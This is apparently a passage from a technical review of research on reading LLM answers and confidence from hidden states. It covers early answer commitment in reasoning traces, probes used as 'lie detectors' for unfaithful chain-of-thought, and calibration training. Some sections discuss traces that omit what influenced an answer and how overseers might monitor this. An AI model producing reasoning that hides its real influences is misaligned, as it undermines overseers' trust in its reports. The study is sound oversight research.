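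The early lead seems to grow with model size. On MMLU, the best probe's average accuracy was 55 per cent for a distilled version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, 73 per cent for one with 32 billion, and 88 per cent for the full model. This is probably because smaller models recall fewer answers and have to work more of them out. But the distilled versions are Qwen2.5 models, so they differ from R1 in more than size. Many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions also failed, possibly because their training was unstable.

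Like Zhang and colleagues, Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high enough, but they used the probe's choice as the answer. According to their abstract, this saved up to 80 per cent of tokens on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA. According to Goodfire's summary, stopping R1 early at a confidence threshold of 95 per cent saved 68 per cent of tokens on MMLU and 33 per cent on GPQA, and kept 96.7 per cent of the original accuracy on MMLU and all of it on GPQA. The small loss of accuracy on MMLU could still be a large relative increase in errors. If the full traces were right 90 per cent of the time, for example, stopping early would raise the error rate from 10 to 13 per cent.

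### Answers that are predictable before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probe used the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the second average from the first. The probe scores a new question by how closely its hidden state aligns with the resulting direction.

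For answers that had been correct, they also replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a subtly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The table shows the range across the five models, except for the gain from reasoning, which is an average.

| Task | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Probe AUROC | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
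| Anachronisms | 1 point | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 0 points | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 9 points | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 10 points | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Cox and colleagues argue that the probes did worse on logic because reasoning is useful there, and the hidden states can't contain an answer before the model works it out in the trace. This is probably part of the explanation, but reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes did much better.

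An answer that can be predicted early can still change. On the anachronisms task, the probes predicted answers almost perfectly and removing the reasoning rarely changed them, but misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers for every model. The models seem to have started with a strong tendency toward one answer, which the text could override.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer by adding that direction to the hidden states at every token after the prompt. This changed answers more often than adding a random vector of the same length. The abstract of *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an alternative title for the same work, reports that answers changed in over 50 per cent of cases, while the full paper reports only that they changed often. The intervention also covered the tokens where the model writes its answer, so it may have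 affected the choice of the final word directly, without changing any earlier belief.

Some of the altered traces included false premises that supported the new answer, such as a claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues see this as evidence that a model can build its reasoning around an answer it already has. But in a sample of 200 changed answers, the judging model labeled 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, and only 47 as having false premises that did support the conclusion. Much of the effect could therefore come from damage to the model's reasoning.

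The results were also much weaker for the one reasoning model tested, GPT-OSS 20B. Its probe had an AUROC above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and adding the probe's direction changed barely more answers than adding random vectors did.

Even when a probe can find a value in the hidden states, the model may not use it in that form. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes to read the carries in addition problems from the hidden states of Olmo-3-7B, and they worked well. Dalton then replaced the hidden states just before one column of the sum with those from a problem with the opposite carry, which should have changed one digit of the answer. None of 64 attempts produced the expected sum. A method that learns which part of the hidden state to swap succeeded in 12.5 per cent of cases on the final version of the model. Dalton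 notes that the choice of interventions could explain the failures, so they do not show that the model ignores the carries.

### Whether the later text still matters

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning trace and looked for the largest jump in its confidence. On average, this jump came after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace for Gemma 4 26B, depending on the dataset, and after 43 to 68 per cent for GPT-OSS 20B. These figures exclude questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, such as the easy ones on which R1 seems to commit to an answer immediately.

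They call the text after the jump epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition maths problems by up to 5. When they altered 20 per cent of the numbers before the jump and cut off the rest of the trace, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs. When they kept the full trace and altered 20 per cent of the numbers after the jump, it stayed the same in 95 per cent. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. The earlier text clearly matters more, but the later text can still change an answer, at least when it contains many errors. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28 per cent of the answers, even though the reasoning that had been enough to produce them was intact.

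In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared text and activations step by step in nine models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they checked whether the model's hidden states already gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether the text had mentioned that answer yet. The two checks agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps. The researchers attribute 58 per cent of the mismatches to models that continue writing after they have committed to an answer.

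That share may be too high. As described, the category includes any step where the two checks disagree and the probability from the hidden states barely changes. That would include a step where the text has already mentioned the correct answer, perhaps while listing the options, but the probability is still low. Both checks also test only for the correct answer, so they cannot detect when a model commits early to a wrong one, which matters more for predicting errors.

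### Removing an article from a forecast

Sarfati and colleagues changed the evidence instead of cutting the trace. Their 8-billion-parameter forecasting model usually receives several news articles with each question. For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons between a full prompt and a reduced one. The model answered each prompt three times.

Removing an article moved the average stated probability by more than 0.05 in 460 of the 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of those (23 per cent), the wording of the trace changed no more than it does between repeated runs on the same prompt. Across all the comparisons, the rank correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the text was only 0.22.

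Sarfati and colleagues also measured the change in the score of a probe trained to predict correctness. This change had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the forecast. In the 107 cases where the text did not change, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They conclude that the probe can serve as a "lie detector" for unfaithful reasoning.

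The comparison between 0.57 and 0.22 is unfair. Only the probe's figure includes 489 cases from a second experiment, which added a fake article. The text measure only counts overlapping words and characters, so it would barely change if "likely" became "unlikely". The probe was trained on the prompt as well as the trace, so removing an article changes its input directly. A much better comparison would use a text reader that received the same prompt and trace and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

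Much of the correlation between the probe's estimate and the model's stated probability probably arises because both come from hidden states in the same computation over the prompt and the trace. Both also track correctness and rank answers about equally well. We would therefore expect them to move together when the evidence changes, whether or not the trace leaves anything out.

Some of the 460 cases may be due to chance. Sarfati and colleagues corrected the text measure for variation between runs, but used a fixed threshold of 0.05 for the forecast. If the stated probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of just 0.066, and the variation were roughly normally distributed, about 460 of the 1,303 comparisons would exceed that threshold even if no article had any influence. There would then be no influence for the trace to show, but the probe's output could still follow the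 forecast, because a run that happens to end with more confidence may also have hidden states that reflect it.

It is also unclear how an overseer would use this result. Measuring the change in the probe's score takes one run with the article and one without, and an overseer who has both can compare the forecasts directly. The probe would be more useful if it could show from a single run that an article had influenced the forecast without appearing in the trace, but this experiment did not test that.

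Adding a fake article gave a very different result. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The forecasting model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81.2 per cent of the questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on another 14.7 per cent. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions, or 2.5 per cent. This rate isn't comparable with the 23 per cent for removed articles, because here a language model checked whether the trace cited the article, while the test for removed articles measured overlap in wording. The model also has no natural way to mention an article that is missing, whereas it can easily cite one that is present.

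### Early answers that are wrong

Sarfati and colleagues tested how much of a larger, 32-billion-parameter forecasting model's forecast exists before any reasoning. They used forced answering, giving the model an empty reasoning block and making it answer immediately. On 67 per cent of the test questions, its answer matched the most common one from ten runs with full reasoning. Its stated confidence was also very similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

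These early answers were often wrong. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4 per cent of cases and made the model more certain of it in 72 per cent. In Kirin's logic puzzles, wrong answers tended to appear earlier in the trace than right ones. An overseer therefore can't assume that a question was easy for a model just because the model settled on an answer at once.

The model's probability distribution over possible answers before reasoning is more informative. Sarfati and colleagues collected the eight most probable forced answers to each question and sorted the questions into thirds by the entropy of those answers' probabilities. After full reasoning, the model was right on about 56 per cent of the questions in the lowest-entropy third, 39 per cent in the middle third and 13 per cent in the highest. The entropy is computed from token probabilities, so it needs no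 probe. Like a probe applied before the reasoning, it cannot be used to distinguish good attempts at a question from bad ones.

They used this and similar signals to decide when the model could skip its reasoning, which cut token use by 30 to 47 per cent with no measurable loss of accuracy. They also suggest retrieving more articles for the high-entropy questions because, they say, reasoning barely helps there. The evidence for that is weak. Reasoning raised accuracy by four percentage points in both the highest-entropy third (from 9 to 13 per cent) and the middle third (from 35 to 39 per cent), and with only about 100 questions in each third, neither gain is clearly different from zero.

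## Why does stated confidence depart from what the activations encode?

A model's stated confidence often disagrees with a probe's estimate, even though the model computes that confidence from its own hidden states and could in principle use anything about correctness that a probe finds there. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, had Qwen3-14B answer short factual questions and trained a probe on the last hidden state before each answer. On a dataset not used to train it, the probe had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.913. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.812, measured only on the 90 per cent of answers where it gave a usable number.

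Stated confidence can differ from a probe's estimate in scale, ranking or both. In the 8-billion-parameter forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied, they differed only in scale. The two ranked predictions about equally well (AUROC 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence), but the probe was better calibrated (ECE 0.044 against 0.093). When the model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right 70 per cent of the time. Rescaling could correct much of that error, but not the worse ranking in Qwen3-14B's stated confidence.

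Researchers have offered three explanations: the model encodes accuracy and stated confidence separately, stated confidence measures how ready the model is to commit to its answer, or the model loses information when it turns an internal signal into a number. More than one could be true.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B two kinds of prompt. One asked the model to solve a problem and did not mention confidence. The other asked the model how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. A linear probe on activations from the first kind predicted how often the model got each question right in 50 attempts. For Qwen, the probe's scores correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rates. A second probe, trained on activations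 from the confidence prompts, predicted the number the model would state. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer, so their directions were nearly orthogonal.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (x, y). The accuracy probe outputs x, and stated confidence rises with y. The two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal, so their cosine similarity is 0. Moving from (2, 1) to (2, 5) raises stated confidence but leaves the accuracy estimate at 2. Such a model could state high confidence on a question it usually gets wrong.

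But orthogonal directions can still carry the same information. Suppose the accuracy probe's direction is the first coordinate and the stated-confidence direction is the second. If the hidden states for four questions were (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), both directions would rank the questions identically. Orthogonality shows only that the two quantities can vary independently. Two arbitrary directions in a large space also usually have a cosine near zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, where a hidden state has 3,584 numbers, the cosine between random directions is typically about 0.02 in absolute value.

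Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and extracted ten directions each for accuracy and confidence instead of one. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96 to 99 per cent of its explanatory power, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96 per cent. The two sets were almost as far apart as random sets, which is good evidence that the encodings are largely separate. They were still partly related, with a correlation of up to 0.40 between their best-matched combinations.

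The relationship between the accuracy and confidence directions also depended on the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed each direction as a difference between average hidden states, such as the average for high stated confidence minus the average for low. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 with the confidence-only prompt, but fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. However, the combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they describe taking the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model would have written any reasoning. Something else about the prompt must therefore explain the reversal.

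### Steering the stated number

To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model states, Miao and Ungar added it to the hidden states while the model wrote its rating. To find the direction, they asked each question under eleven sets of instructions that encouraged anything from extreme caution to confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25 per cent from the average for ratings above 75, then averaged the differences over all questions. The table shows the mean stated confidence on MATH, in per cent.

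| Model | Direction subtracted (−0.75) | No steering | Direction added (+0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |

Steering along the direction changes the confidence a model states. When Miao and Ungar applied the MATH direction to general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the same range of steering moved Llama's average stated confidence from 3.6 to 76.2 per cent, but Qwen's only from 58.3 to 68.8.

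It is less clear that the direction represents a judgement about the answer. Some of the instructions told the model which numbers to use, for example to stay below 20 for most problems, so the direction may partly encode an instruction to write a high or low number. Subtracting within each question also removes most information about difficulty, so the direction would by design have little to do with accuracy.

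Miao and Ungar then used steering to improve calibration. For each question, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly, and chose a steering strength that would on average make the model state that estimate. On MATH, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama (a factor of 4.0), from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral (10.6) and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen (3.4). These factors span a wider range than the four to seven that the paper gives.

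Much of this gain must come from the probe, since steering makes the model repeat the probe's estimate. The comparison leaves out the probe's own ECE and the ECE of unsteered confidence after ordinary rescaling, which makes steering's contribution hard to tell. The experiment shows that steering can make stated confidence follow an internal accuracy signal, but it doesn't explain what determines stated confidence without steering.

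### Readiness to commit

Stated confidence may come from a separate evaluation after the model has answered. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that intervening on the last token before the answer, whose hidden state determines the first answer token's probabilities, did not affect the model's stated confidence. The hidden state just after the answer did affect it.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that this later evaluation is mainly about whether to stand by the answer. The experiment has two phases:

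1. The model answers a question and, in a separate step, states its confidence on a scale of ten labelled classes or from 0 to 100. It does not know that another decision will follow.
2. The model sees its answer again and either commits to it, in which case a fictitious user will receive the answer, or abstains by saying "I don't know".

Kumaran then measures how well the confidence from the first phase predicts each outcome:

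decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

With AUROCs of 0.75 for abstention and 0.60 for correctness, for example, the gap is +0.15.

Kumaran tested four models without reasoning traces (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The gap was +0.05 to +0.26 for confidence stated as a class in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and near zero or negative for calibrated token probabilities in seven of the eight. Token probabilities also predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the stated class.

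A positive gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures commitment. Suppose stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, takes the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 equally often, and the model abstains whenever it is below 0.6. Confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.76, because some answers at 0.9 are wrong and some at 0.3 are right. The gap between the two AUROCs is +0.24, even though stated confidence is a calibrated estimate of correctness.

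Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to solve it by using linear regression to remove the part of stated confidence that can be predicted from the token probabilities. The residual still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. In the reverse analysis, which removed the part of the token probabilities that could be predicted from stated confidence, the residual predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

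Kumaran found that the residual predicts abstention but not correctness, so stated confidence and the later decision share a component unrelated to correctness. That component could be a readiness to commit or a persistent error in the model's estimate of whether it is right. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be noise and would predict neither outcome. That doesn't follow if the model's decision uses the same noisy estimate. When noise makes an answer look better than it is, the model will state higher confidence and will also be more likely to commit, so the residual would still predict abstention.

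The gap also appeared in four reasoning models: Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched on. Across four benchmarks, it was positive in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, with a median of +0.16. The residual analysis is less informative for these models because token probabilities no longer predict correctness clearly better than stated confidence does. Stated confidence was the better predictor in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had both measures.

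### Commitment in the activations

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's hidden state just after the answer, before the model had seen the second phase. A probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. The two probes' directions were again nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.01.

The correctness probe did about as well as a classifier that combined token probabilities with both kinds of stated confidence, so in this experiment the hidden states showed little sign of containing information about correctness that the outputs lacked. But the decision probe beat the corresponding classifier by about 0.12, so the information missing from the outputs was mostly about the model's coming decision.

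Kumaran used steering to test whether this state affects behaviour. He compared hidden states from answers with high and low stated confidence to find a direction, then removed the part it shared with an equivalent direction for token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15 per cent of questions. Steering along the direction specific to token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision seems to depend on both signals. Kumaran did not run this test on Gemma 3, where the two directions overlapped too much to separate (cosine similarity 0.80).

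A model's commitment to an answer can also make a probe less accurate. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared a correctness probe with a model's stated confidence before and after a user tried to persuade the model about an answer it had already given. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649, while that of stated confidence rose from 0.564 to 0.729, so stated confidence became the more useful of the two. The probe's score had increased on wrong answers that the model kept, which made it better at predicting whether an answer would persist but worse at predicting whether it was true.

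### Loss in reporting

The model may also lose information when it converts a graded internal signal into a number. Suppose the internal probabilities of three answers are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, and the model reports 9 out of 10 for each. Rescaling cannot recover their order. If the model reported 9.9, 9.5 and 9.1 instead, the numbers would still be bunched together, but rescaling could spread them out.

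Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, looked for such losses in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using eight classification tasks and two in which the model writes its own answer. For classification, they compared the model's stated confidence score, from 0 to 10, with the probability it gave its chosen option, computed from its logits (the raw output scores for each token). The mean correlation across individual questions was only 0.135.

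Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, tended to bunch their stated scores near the top of the scale. Their stated confidence had a mean ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models. In a regression over 363 results, a wider spread of stated scores went with a higher correlation, as expected if bunching hides differences between questions. But a wider spread also went with larger differences between the stated score and the logit-based probability, so spreading the scores out can preserve their ranking without making them accurate.

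These results do not directly measure what the activations encode. The model computes logits from its last hidden state, and a probe on a middle layer may find information that is missing from them. Logits are also not ground truth, since a model can give a wrong option a probability close to 1. The low correlation may come partly from the logits, because instruction-tuned models often had probabilities bunched near 1 as well. When both measures barely vary, their correlation can be low even if the model reports its confidence faithfully.

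Zhang and colleagues found that adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the model's stated confidence while weakening its link to the logits. Asking the model to make its stated confidence reflect its final-layer probabilities did not significantly help.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found a similar dependence on format in five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They asked the models to express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, where a wrong answer would lose two points. The number had a rank correlation of 0.126 with the label and −0.069 with the choice. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed on 26.8 per cent of those questions.

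This fits poorly with the view that stated confidence measures commitment, because choosing to answer or pass is itself a commitment. The models are much smaller than Kumaran's, and so many of the stated confidences were near the top of the scale that they varied too little to predict much. Still, the finding suggests that Kumaran's result may not hold for every model or every way of asking.

Loss can't account for all of Kumaran's results either. Rounding every score to 9 would blur the internal signal, but it would not add a component that predicts a later decision. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studied computations that ran on corrupted input. It concludes that stated confidence acts as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible, even though the hidden states contain a clear signal of the corruption. Such a check could link the two explanations, because it would discard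 most of the detail and could also influence whether the model commits.

### Rewarding accurate reports

If the problem lies in how models learn to report confidence, training should be able to improve it. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead use a method they call RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model states a confidence q, and with c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

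R = c − (q − c)²

With a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Without the point for a correct answer, a model could earn the maximum reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

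Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLCR reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 62.1 per cent with RLCR and 63.0 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered ECE only to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the extra reasoning.

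The AUROC of 0.69 was well above the 0.55 of a linear probe on the ordinarily trained model. But that probe used only the last layer, and Xi and colleagues found that probes worked best about 60 to 65 per cent of the way through the model. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, so the information was already available elsewhere. The dataset may also have made ranking easier, because Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, and a model could learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing.

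Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that using a single reward for both accuracy and calibration makes training harder. When a model is overconfident, making its correct answers more likely tends to raise its confidence further, while better calibration requires lowering it. This conflict concerns the steps training takes, so it is consistent with the result that RLCR's best possible outcome is both accurate and calibrated.

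DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization) has the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The correctness reward trains only the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward trains only the confidence. The target confidence is a weighted average of the attempt's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the share of correct attempts at the same question. With equal weights and six of eight attempts correct, the target is 0.875 for a correct attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one.

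On five sets of maths problems, DCPO gave Qwen3-8B an average ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 before training and 0.139 for RLCR. DCPO's advantage over RLCR was larger in accuracy, 60.8 per cent against 56.5 per cent. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between the two rewards, ECE rose to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent.

DCPO's confidence reward can still encourage some overconfidence. It penalises the absolute distance from the target, so a model minimises the penalty by stating the median target, not the mean. In the example, a model that could not tell its correct attempts from its wrong ones would do best to state 0.875 every time, although it was right only 75 per cent of the time. The paper's proof of optimal calibration assumes a different kind of penalty, such as the Brier score.

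### Training on examples of confidence

A simpler approach is to fine-tune a model on answers labeled with suitable confidence numbers. Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a pre-registered study, meaning that the method and success criteria were fixed in advance. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target confidence for that question. To avoid training on false answers, the plan was to keep only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was correct.

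The pre-registered test failed. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 per cent. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could do well in training by stating 95 per cent every time.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the original plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled confidence numbers stayed at 0.501. But the model now almost always stated either 5 or 95 per cent. Its answers were correct 22.3 per cent of the time when it stated 5 per cent and 77.1 per cent of the time when it stated 95 per cent, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was again lower than before training, at 49.7 per cent. Probes on the original model's last answer token still ranked its answers better, with an AUROC of 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 at a middle one.

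Xi and colleagues trained more directly on activations. They sampled reasoning traces from Qwen3-14B, replaced the confidence stated in each trace with a probe's score, and used another model to discard traces whose wording no longer matched the new score. They then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on the remaining traces. The fine-tuned model outputs its confidence as text, without a probe.

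### Better ranking or only better numbers?

Since rescaling can't raise AUROC, a rise shows that training changed more than the scale. In the table, "before" means the original model, except for RLCR and DCPO, where it means a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Method | Test questions | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling only (Xi) | Three new factual datasets | 0.542, 0.274 | 0.715, 0.714 |
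| Training on probe scores (Xi) | Three new factual datasets | 0.542, 0.113 | 0.715, 0.783 |
| RLCR | HotpotQA | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| DCPO | MATH-500 | 0.105, 0.049 | 0.475, 0.861 |
| Examples, low confidence filtered out | TriviaQA | Not reported | 0.554, 0.509 |
| Examples, no filter | TriviaQA | Not reported | 0.554, 0.774 |

Training can clearly do more than rescale, but ECE alone would not have shown this. On the trivia questions used for fitting, rescaling gave Qwen3-14B an ECE of 0.013, slightly better than the 0.024 from training on probe scores. Ghosh and colleagues show how a poor signal can look well calibrated. On 842 questions, their calibrated stated confidence and their probe had almost the same ECE, 0.033 and 0.034. But resolution, which measures how much the share of correct answers differs between bins, was 0.032 for the stated confidence and 0.052 for the probe.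 Most of the stated values lay close to the overall accuracy, much as if every answer had been given the same score.

A higher AUROC after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model has learned to report the signal a probe found in its original activations. Fine-tuning also changes the activations, and the model may only have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. The results of Xi and colleagues give some support to the view that the model does learn to report the signal. Where the original model's stated confidence most exceeded the probe's score, a model trained on probe scores stayed within 0.16 of the probe on average, while one trained in the same way on the original model's stated confidence differed from the probe by 0.59.

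This improvement is also possible without a probe. ConfTuner, which trains the final confidence number directly on whether the answer was correct, reached an AUROC of 0.815 on the three new datasets, higher than the 0.783 from training on probe scores. Its ECE was slightly worse, at 0.125, and its final number more often contradicted the confidence stated earlier in the reasoning.

The probe also had limits that training could not remove. Xi and colleagues found that it mostly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it could not. When they compared answers to the same question, its AUROC for Qwen3-14B was only 0.650. They also asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score for that answer was still 0.67. The other confidence measures, including those of the newly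 trained models, ranged from 0.65 to 0.89.

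## Which readout carries over to new subjects and datasets?

An overseer would mostly use a trained probe on answers nobody has graded, often on subjects missing from the probe's training data. On such answers, a readout may no longer rank correct answers above wrong ones, or it may still rank them well but be poorly calibrated.

Suppose the hidden states on a new dataset differ in a way that lowers a probe's weighted sum by 2 for every answer. An answer that would have scored 0.88 now scores 0.5, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. A modest number of answers from the new dataset, marked right or wrong, would be enough to estimate the shift and undo it.

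### Probes that fail on new data

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that error detectors trained on one dataset transfer poorly to others. This raised the possibility that models have no general internal signal of correctness.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) showed in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* how a detector can score well without detecting errors. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked statements that the supplied documents did not support. The models had to answer questions, write summaries or turn structured data into prose. In the test data for Llama-2 7B, about 82 per cent of the data-to-prose responses contained a hallucination, compared with about 34 per cent of the others. A rule that flags every data-to-prose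 response and nothing else therefore had an AUROC of 0.712. Two kinds of probe from earlier work scored 0.704 and 0.714, and ReDeEP, a leading method based partly on attention patterns, scored 0.733 to 0.746.

A probe can easily learn the same rule. The data-to-prose prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe on the last token recognised them perfectly. A logistic probe detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80 on the whole collection, but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied the probe to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored 0.51, and four other methods that use the model's internals scored 0.48 to 0.55. Part of the original 0.80 came from telling the tasks apart, so the drop to 0.51 overstates the loss, but the weaker signal within each task did not carry over to SQuAD either.

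Levinstein and Herrmann tested the true-or-false classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on hidden states. Its accuracy fell to chance when they negated the test sentences, so it had apparently learned something closer to "true and contains no negation" than to "true".

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tried to strengthen a linear probe by adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input, which change the hidden states the probe receives. This usually helped when the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset. For Qwen3-32B, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868 on trivia and from 0.737 to 0.838 on medical exam questions. They then trained on two of the three datasets and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B.

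| Test set left out of training | Linear probe | Probe with added vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

This is a hard test because the datasets differ in format as well as subject. One has short-answer questions, one has multiple-choice questions, and one has problems that require worked solutions. Still, the added vectors clearly helped only on trivia, and the plain probe did better on maths.

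Neither Dubanowska and colleagues nor Mrykhin and Malykh tested a text readout on the same transfer as their probes. Their results show that probes can fail almost completely, but stated confidence or a text reader might have failed just as badly.

### From trivia to other facts

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) did test the alternatives. Their probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. Its direction is the difference between the average state for trivia questions the model answered correctly and the average for those it got wrong. They chose the layer using a separate set of trivia questions.

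They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a text classifier. They trained the classifier on an OpenAI model's embeddings of the questions, using the same trivia labels as for the probe. The table gives AUROC averaged over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | Probe | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
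| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

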